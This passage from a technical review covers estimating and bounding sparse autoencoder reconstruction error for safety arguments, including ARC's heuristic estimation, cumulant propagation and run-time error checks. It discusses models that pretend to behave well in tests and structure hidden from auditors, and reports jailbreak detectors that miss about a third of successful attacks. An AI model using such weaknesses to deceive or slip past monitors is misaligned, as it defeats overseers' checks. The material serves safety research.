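With a margin of 5, the worst-case proof gives no guarantee. If the shifts are independent, the total exceeds 5 in 299 of the 4,096 equally likely combinations, or about 7%. If every pair of shifts instead has a correlation of 0.5, the second sum becomes 66 and the typical total shift rises to √78 ≈ 8.8. With perfect correlation, it reaches the worst case of 12.

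Independence helps less if the layers stretch the errors. In the earlier crosscoder example, 12 layers that each stretched errors by a factor of 1.5 gave a bound of 257. If every layer stretched every error by that much, independent errors would add up to about 116. But an estimate can use the typical stretch instead of the largest one. For example, a layer that doubles one coordinate and halves the other has a Lipschitz constant of 2, but it stretches a vector in a random direction by only about 1.46.

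### When the presumption fails

These estimates can be completely wrong. A number x near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so presuming independence gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that x and x + 1 are both prime. This implies that, with probability 1, there are infinitely many such pairs. In fact, the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

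Christiano and colleagues explain that the probability in such an argument covers only chance, not the risk that a connection was left out of the argument. In the terms used for certificates, the method is unsound because it can give a probability of 1 to a false claim.

The overlooked connection can be much harder to spot than the one between consecutive numbers. By a similar argument, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ should almost certainly have solutions in positive whole numbers, but it has none. The argument fails because an algebraic formula links the solutions. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

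Christiano and colleagues wanted to turn this style of reasoning into a program, which they called a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker has no answer until it gets a proof. They listed six properties a good estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates of its terms, and repeating an argument shouldn't change the result.

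Even a perfect estimator could become less accurate when given a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true total is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate away from it. Someone who picks arguments to mislead the estimator can usually succeed.

### Measuring how much an explanation explains

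Surprise accounting is the center's method for scoring an explanation. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin flip:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. These terms correspond to proof length and tightness, but unlike those, they have the same unit, so one can add them.

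The center's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its two halves read the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of those inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
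| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so after the first observation each of the 256 results takes log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits to encode. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. This saves 15 bits in encoding the results, but describing the pattern takes 15 bits, so the total barely changes. The last observation shows that one half is the exact opposite of the other. One of them must then be TRUE, so the explanation now proves that the output is always TRUE.

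The two middle explanations prove nothing, but they still get credit for making the result less surprising. This is the main difference from compact proofs, where an almost complete explanation can give a vacuous bound.

The Alignment Research Center also estimated the accuracy of the Max-of-K model that Gross and colleagues had studied. Its method roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The center reports that its estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds are. However, as described earlier, the unexplained parts of that model were not pure noise.

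### Competing with sampling

Since 2025 the center has mostly judged its estimates by comparing them with random sampling. It conjectures that a good enough explanation always allows an estimate at least as accurate as sampling with the same computation (the matching sampling principle).

More precisely, let M be a network with parameters θ, which takes a context c and an input x. The goal is to estimate its average output over random inputs x for a given c. According to the Alignment Research Center, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π that is not much longer than θ itself, such that for any tolerance ε:

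- G takes about as long as running M on 1/ε² inputs.
- G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of M's output, which is what 1/ε² samples would achieve.
- G is mechanistic.

The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, the explanation could simply state the answer.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes it roughly as never assuming that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a function has 2ⁿ possible inputs and the default estimate of its average output is 0. If it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives only 100/2ⁿ, because it still counts every unchecked input as 0. An estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the function always outputs 1.

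Understanding structure could help most with rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its own probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million. The 10⁻¹⁸ figure depends heavily on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

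The principle doesn't require the estimator to check that its explanation is true. The center argues that this is acceptable if the explanation comes from a process that tracked the network's training, and the method is accurate on average over the randomness in training. But without this check, a wrong explanation can make a dangerous network look safe, whereas in a compact proof it can only weaken the bound.

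### Propagating cumulants through a random network

The strongest results so far are for MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating such a network's average output on Gaussian noise from its weights, without running any inputs through it.

Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a layer are the neurons' average activations, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The method has four steps:

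1. Start with the cumulants of the input. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each weight matrix, combine the cumulants according to the weights.
3. At each activation function, replace the function with a polynomial approximation and calculate the new cumulants, up to a chosen order K.
4. At the output, read off the mean.

For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians and one neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂). The input to the ReLU has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π) ≈ 2.0. A second neuron, ReLU(4x₁ + 3x₂), has the same average. Suppose the next layer subtracts one output from the other. If the two outputs were independent, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 4.1. But the neurons have the same inputs and similar weights, so their outputs usually rise and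 fall together, and the actual standard deviation is about 0.97. An estimator that ignored the covariance would carry this overestimate into every later layer.

Dropping the cumulants above order K is a more general presumption of independence. It allows for relationships among up to K activations at once and presumes that larger groups have no further relationships.

The simplest version of this fails because cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once don't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues handle these separately. With this correction, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ in wide networks, where n is the number of neurons per layer, whereas it stopped falling when they left the correction out.

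Two theorems about the method assume that the weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance 2/n, the number of layers is fixed and the activation functions are polynomials. Both hold as n grows, provided that ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. The first is that the basic method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², which matches sampling. The second is that, if ε² is at most of order 1/n², storing the cumulants more compactly cuts the time to order n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n, ignoring constants.

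The experiments used ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to it. They tested networks with 256 neurons per layer and estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, the factor was 10 to 100. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4, so tracking more cumulants doesn't always help.

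The comparison counts arithmetic operations instead of running time, and the current code spends most of that time on other steps. A more basic problem is that the methods break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the center to improve these estimates.

### Estimating rare events

Wu and colleagues also tested how well the method estimates small probabilities. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of passing that threshold. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. If the probability is well below 1 in 5,695, that many samples would usually include no inputs above the threshold, and guessing zero would be more accurate than sampling.

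The method's typical error was under 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, or about two in a million. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 1.7 million tests without a failure, by the zero-failure formula from the last section. The method also beat every alternative tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

This line of work began with language models. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center describes his earlier work with Gabriel Wu (not the Wu of the random-MLP paper) on estimating the chance of rare outputs. Methods that used a model's internals did better than naive sampling. The team then moved to random MLPs, where the theory is simpler.

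Estimates like these could eventually help with training. A dangerous event that happens once in a billion inputs may never occur during ordinary training, in which case the model can't learn to avoid it. Cumulant propagation gives an estimate of the event's probability that varies smoothly with the weights, so a developer could train the model to reduce that estimate directly. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version in which they trained a small network to imitate a random one. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates are only reliably accurate for random networks, and the small network stopped being random as it learned.

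### Trained networks are much harder

If an estimate's average error over random networks is small, its error is small for most of them. For example, if the mean squared error is ε², at most 1% of the networks can have an error above 10ε. But this doesn't bound the error for a particular trained network, because training selects weights that would be extremely unlikely to come up at random.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models that shows how quickly the problem gets harder. The center has mostly studied models that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence:

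| Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

For the smallest model, the researchers worked out how its output changes in each region of the input space. From this they estimated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate, using only a few calculations. They put the total surprise at around 40 bits and think they understand the model fully.

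The same approach doesn't work for the 432-parameter model because it has far too many regions. The researchers instead looked for features and found that five of its 16 hidden neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far. Most of the others have denser connections, which are harder to interpret. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the researchers didn't account for the approximation error. The result is much like a sparse autoencoder's list of readable features with an unexplained reconstruction error, even though this model is millions of times smaller than a typical language model.

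The center has made the 432-parameter model a public challenge and says matching sampling on it would be a major breakthrough. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its post on the random-network results, says the methods must handle trained networks to be useful in practice. One idea is for the explanation to describe a more structured distribution of weights, so that the trained weights would look like a random draw from it.

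### Could a network hide its structure?

The accuracy of an estimator that presumes independence depends on how well we search for exceptions, and some exceptions may be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. The Alignment Research Center accepts that analysing a network would be hopeless if someone had scrambled its weights in this way. It proposes watching the network during training and recording structure as it forms. This wouldn't help with a finished model if nobody had monitored its training.

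The hope that there is always something to record comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output.

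The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit acted like a random shuffle, each of them would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,000 such cases. The probability of finding none would be roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

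According to the conjecture, there is a fast program that takes a circuit and an explanation and checks whether to accept the explanation. Every circuit with this property has a reasonably short explanation that the program accepts, while 99% of random circuits have none that it accepts. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes random neural networks as another setting for the idea. No one seems to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture.

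Even if the conjecture is true, the checker would not be sound. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and transforms the rest with no visible pattern. By the same kind of calculation, it has about a 37% chance of having the property. The checker must accept every circuit that has the property, and nothing visible distinguishes those circuits from the other 63%, so it would presumably have to accept the others too. The conjecture is also only that explanations exist, and finding them could still be infeasible.

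Some coincidences have no reason, and Hilton replies that the principle allows for this. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. The principle applies only when there are far more coincidences than luck would produce.

The Alignment Research Center also links to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, on obstacles to its plans. Perhaps the most serious is that many facts about a trained model have no explanation inside it. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because its training text did, and an estimator has to treat that as given. But an estimator that can treat any reliable pattern as given could also accept "this model behaves well in tests", which would be true even of a model that was only pretending. The method needs some way to tell these two kinds of pattern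 apart.

The center's partial answer is that we can safely learn about the outside world from samples, because nothing has optimised the world to fool us. Training may have optimised the model to fool us, so its internals need a mechanistic analysis. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't settle which facts stored in a model's weights need an explanation.

Another obstacle is that a search for explanations could use up its available computation on harmless patterns before it reached the dangerous ones. The center conjectures that finding a good enough explanation takes no more computation than training the model, which would at most roughly double the total. It also says that Matolcsi's posts predate much of its current research. But it admits that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and says that continued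 failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Applying this to reconstruction error

None of these papers and posts applies the method to the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder. The center mentions SAEs mainly for comparison, because its own explanations might also include a trained model of a network's activations.

In principle, one could pass cumulants instead of zonotopes through the two-branch network that Ladner and Althoff built to bound e. In the running example, the goal would be to estimate the distribution of w·e. If it were Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the error would cross the margin of 5 about three times in 10 million. With a standard deviation of 2, it would do so 0.6% of the time. The calculation would also have to track how e depends on x.

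The existing theorems don't cover sparse autoencoder error in a language model. They apply to MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs, whereas a language model has attention layers, trained weights and text inputs. The autoencoder is also trained, and Engels and colleagues found that the activation predicts a large part of its error, e. An estimator that treated e as independent noise would ignore this structure.

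## Can the error be removed or caught at run time instead of bounded?

The error can be removed or caught at run time, but each method reduces capability, causes refusals or takes more compute. A developer could deploy the model that runs on reconstructions, so that the error never reaches the output. They could also keep the original model, measure the error on each input and have the model refuse inputs where it is too large, or build a model that leaves less unexplained.

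### Deploying the model that runs on x̂

If a developer replaces x with x̂ at one layer, for every token, everything after that layer depends only on the features, so an argument about the features applies to the deployed model. In the running example, that model's score is w·x̂ = −5, so its behaviour is safe whatever the error was.

Running a model on an autoencoder's reconstructions makes it less capable. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one late layer of GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder still scored 98.2% on loss recovered, the lenient measure described earlier.

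Fine-tuning can partly undo the increase in loss that reconstruction error causes. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) kept the autoencoder fixed and made small changes to the language model around it. For Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, this closed 30% to 55% of the gap between the original model's loss and its loss when running on reconstructions. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tuned the autoencoder instead. On their own, small trainable layers placed after the autoencoder gave about 60% of that improvement, but they added little once the autoencoder had been fine-tuned.

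Newer results from computer vision also show that replacing activations with reconstructions can reduce performance. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) measured a detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. The AUROC fell from 0.872 to 0.837 when the detector ran on reconstructions alone. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), image classifiers performed almost normally when transcoders replaced only the late MLPs, but got worse when transcoders replaced the MLPs in every layer for every part of the image. This is consistent with the earlier result for the 18-layer language model with all its MLPs replaced.

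A replacement that disagrees with the original can still be a good product, because a developer who deploys it only needs it to be useful and safe. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) holds that a replacement model should explain behaviour on its own and react to perturbations as the original does. These requirements matter to someone who wants to understand the original.

### The labels can still be wrong

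Removing the error makes the output depend only on the features, but the features may still be labelled incorrectly. Wrong labels don't affect a proof that uses only numerical values, such as w·x̂ = −5, but an argument like "no weapons feature is active" relies on the labels being correct.

Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A common scoring method gives a high score to an explanation that covers every use of "stop", which is too broad. Gao and colleagues add that this kind of mistake gets worse in larger autoencoders, whose features are more specific. Overly broad labels are a particular problem for safety arguments that rely on a feature being inactive. If a "weapons" feature responds only to firearms, its inactivity rules out much less than an auditor would think.

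*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) tested labels more directly by having a language model predict each feature's strength from its written explanation, then running a small Pythia model on the predicted strengths. Replacing every feature of one transcoder this way raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint 10% to 15% of the way through training, which was about as bad as setting the MLP's output to zero. Some of the damage may come from poor predictions instead of poor explanations, but either way the labels did not carry enough information to run the model.

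Labels can also fail on new kinds of input. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations does not guarantee how its features behave outside the training distribution. A feature may detect an unfamiliar concept accurately but cover only part of it.

### Checking each input as it arrives

The second option keeps the original model and computes e exactly for every input, so it needs no bound over a whole region. The system answers if the margin exceeds K · ‖e‖ and otherwise refuses. If K is valid, an attacker can't defeat this check with an unusual prompt, because the system measures the error on that prompt.

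In the running example, however, the system would refuse almost every input, because it answers only if the error is shorter than the margin of 5, and a typical error has length 20.

A better check is to measure only the error's component along the safety direction, w·e, and refuse if it is 5 or more. With the Gaussian error of standard deviation 2 from the last section, the system would refuse about 0.6% of inputs. But w·x̂ + w·e equals w·x, so the check amounts to computing the score from the real activation. This doesn't require the features, though they help to explain the score.

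This works because the example has a single linear step after the activation. In a deep network, no fixed direction w determines the output. The nearest equivalent is the gradient of the safety score s at the reconstruction, which gives

s(x) = s(x̂) + ∇s(x̂) · e + R, with |R| ≤ (L/2) · ‖e‖².

L limits how quickly the gradient changes between x̂ and x. For a linear score, L is 0, so the check is exact. For an error of length 20, R could be as large as 200 · L. If the gradient term is 2, only 3 of the margin is left, and the check succeeds only if L is below 0.015. Proving a bound that small for the later layers of a transformer is hard for the same reasons as finding a small K.

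A system can avoid both constants by running the later layers twice, on x and on x̂, and answering only when the two decisions agree. Every answer it gives is then one that the model running on reconstructions would also give, so a guarantee about that model carries over. This requires more compute and causes more refusals, especially for long answers. If the two runs agreed on each token independently with probability 98%, they would agree on all of a 100-token answer only 13% of the time.

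The system also needs a safe fallback when a check fails. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses SAE features to improve CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and returns to CLIP's original output when the reconstruction error is too large. This protects accuracy but would not suit a safety system, because the unmodified model would handle the inputs that the features explain worst. A safety system would have to refuse or hand over to a more restricted model.

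### Using the error as an alarm

A large error can also serve as a sign that an input is unusual, without any comparison with a margin. Suresh and colleagues combine the error with a measure of how surprising the active features are:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / v + Σ fᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ),

where v is the median squared error on the training data and pᵢ is how often feature i is active there. They tested this score on a 25-million-parameter model that they had trained on children's stories without typos. With the alarm threshold two standard deviations above the average, the score flagged 99.8% of stories with typos in 80% of their words, and 2.3% of clean stories. Lowering the threshold to one standard deviation raised the false-alarm rate to 14.8%.

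Even a 2.3% false-alarm rate would be high in deployment. If 100 out of a million inputs were dangerous and the alarm caught them all, it would also go off for about 23,000 harmless ones.

Subtler changes are harder to detect. When only 20% of the words had typos, the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.815. On Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues tried to tell successful jailbreak prompts from failed ones using only the number of extra active features. This flagged 32% of the failed prompts and missed 33% of the successful ones. Refusing a failed jailbreak does little harm, so the 32% is a poor guide to the effect on ordinary users, but missing a third of the successful jailbreaks is a serious weakness.

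*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a much better result, an AUROC of about 0.999 for a detector based on an autoencoder's reconstruction error. But its safe inputs came from a standard benchmark and may be easier to tell from attacks than messier inputs from real users. The detector in the similarly titled *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) had trouble with one type of attack when the false-alarm rate was fixed at 1%.

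Checking the features instead of the error can also miss unfamiliar inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's active features with those typical of its predicted class. With the threshold set to reject 5% of normal images, 26% of images of unfamiliar things still passed on average, and 84% passed on the hardest test set.

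A small error doesn't show that an input is normal, either. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) explains that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct some points far from their training data, and that attackers can exploit this. The margin check still works on such inputs, because a small enough error can't change the score enough to matter, however strange the input is. An auditor who relies on labels could still be misled, since the labels may not hold for these inputs.

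The size of the error is also a poor guide to whether the features predict behaviour correctly. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders at one location in Gemma-3 1B on three language tasks. The unexplained variance on a prompt correlated only weakly (−0.11 to −0.01) with mistakes in predicting which direction combined features would push the model's behaviour.

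### Training a model to leave less over

The third option is to change the model so that less of it needs explaining. The methods described earlier (training autoencoders for verification, limiting Lipschitz constants and penalising feature interactions) make the reconstruction error easier to bound but don't explain it.

A developer could instead fine-tune a model towards its explanation. In the Max-of-4 models, this might mean removing everything except the first pattern from the attention table, which Gross thought would probably improve the model. A proof would then have no leftover to bound in that table. The low-rank fine-tuning above is a weaker version of this for language models. It adapts a model to its reconstructions but leaves 45% to 70% of the gap in loss. Going further would require an explanation good enough to train towards. Researchers have one for picking the largest of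 four numbers, but not for a general language model.

Another approach is to train an interpretable model from scratch. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each neuron has so few connections that researchers can study the model's own parts directly, without an autoencoder and therefore without reconstruction error.

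To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that could do a task while everything else stayed frozen at its average activation. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. The circuit that selects a single or double quote to end a string has 12 nodes and nine connections. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that the model would make mistakes on very long lists, and it did, even with nothing frozen.

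The parts outside a circuit remain unexplained, and freezing them at their averages is not a worst-case test. Hadad and colleagues found that many circuits that pass such tests fail a provable version of them. Gao and colleagues themselves call the test imperfect and note that some nodes still mix several concepts, especially in harder tasks. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

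The main obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is also unsolved, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones, with trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two. But each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder, so it reintroduces reconstruction error.

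### Decomposing the weights under attack

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, leave the model as it is and split its weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where each term u_c v_cᵀ is a simple "subcomponent" and Δ is whatever the subcomponents miss. Δ plays the same role for weights as e does for activations.

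For every token, a second network estimates each subcomponent's importance on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then checks that the model still works when the unimportant ones are scaled down. Some of the scalings are random, while an adversary picks others to do as much damage as possible. A subcomponent with importance 0 can be scaled by any factor from 0 to 1, and Δ always counts as unimportant. This resembles pessimal ablation, except that the adversary's search doesn't prove that the worst case it finds is the worst possible.

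The adversary prevents trivial decompositions. Without it, one could invent a separate component for every training example and call all the others unimportant, which would explain each example perfectly but uselessly. If the unimportant components make no difference in any combination, the explanations of two inputs can be merged and still work for both. An auditor would need this to reason about many inputs at once.

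Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, with an average of 205 needed for any one token. Without Δ, the model performed as follows:

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
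| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These figures cover all the attention and MLP matrices at once, while the GPT-4 autoencoder's 10% came from replacing a single layer. The two models also differ so much in size that the comparison is only rough.

The results against a determined adversary are much worse. The average KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore change the output completely, and a test that stopped at 20 steps would have missed most of the damage.

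Bushnaq and colleagues think the decomposition can be made much more robust, but they don't think it should have to withstand every attack. An adversary can add up tiny, random interference from many unused parts, and requiring the decomposition to withstand this might exclude short explanations that are right in almost every practical case. They suggest requiring robustness only to the changes people are likely to make. That is sensible for understanding or editing a model, but a proof that covers every combination would still have to account for the interference.

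The decomposition also leaves much of the computation unexplained. Researchers have only begun to study how subcomponents interact inside the MLPs' nonlinear steps. The network that assigns the subcomponents' importance values is itself a transformer that nobody has explained, so an auditor who relies on them has to trust a second model.
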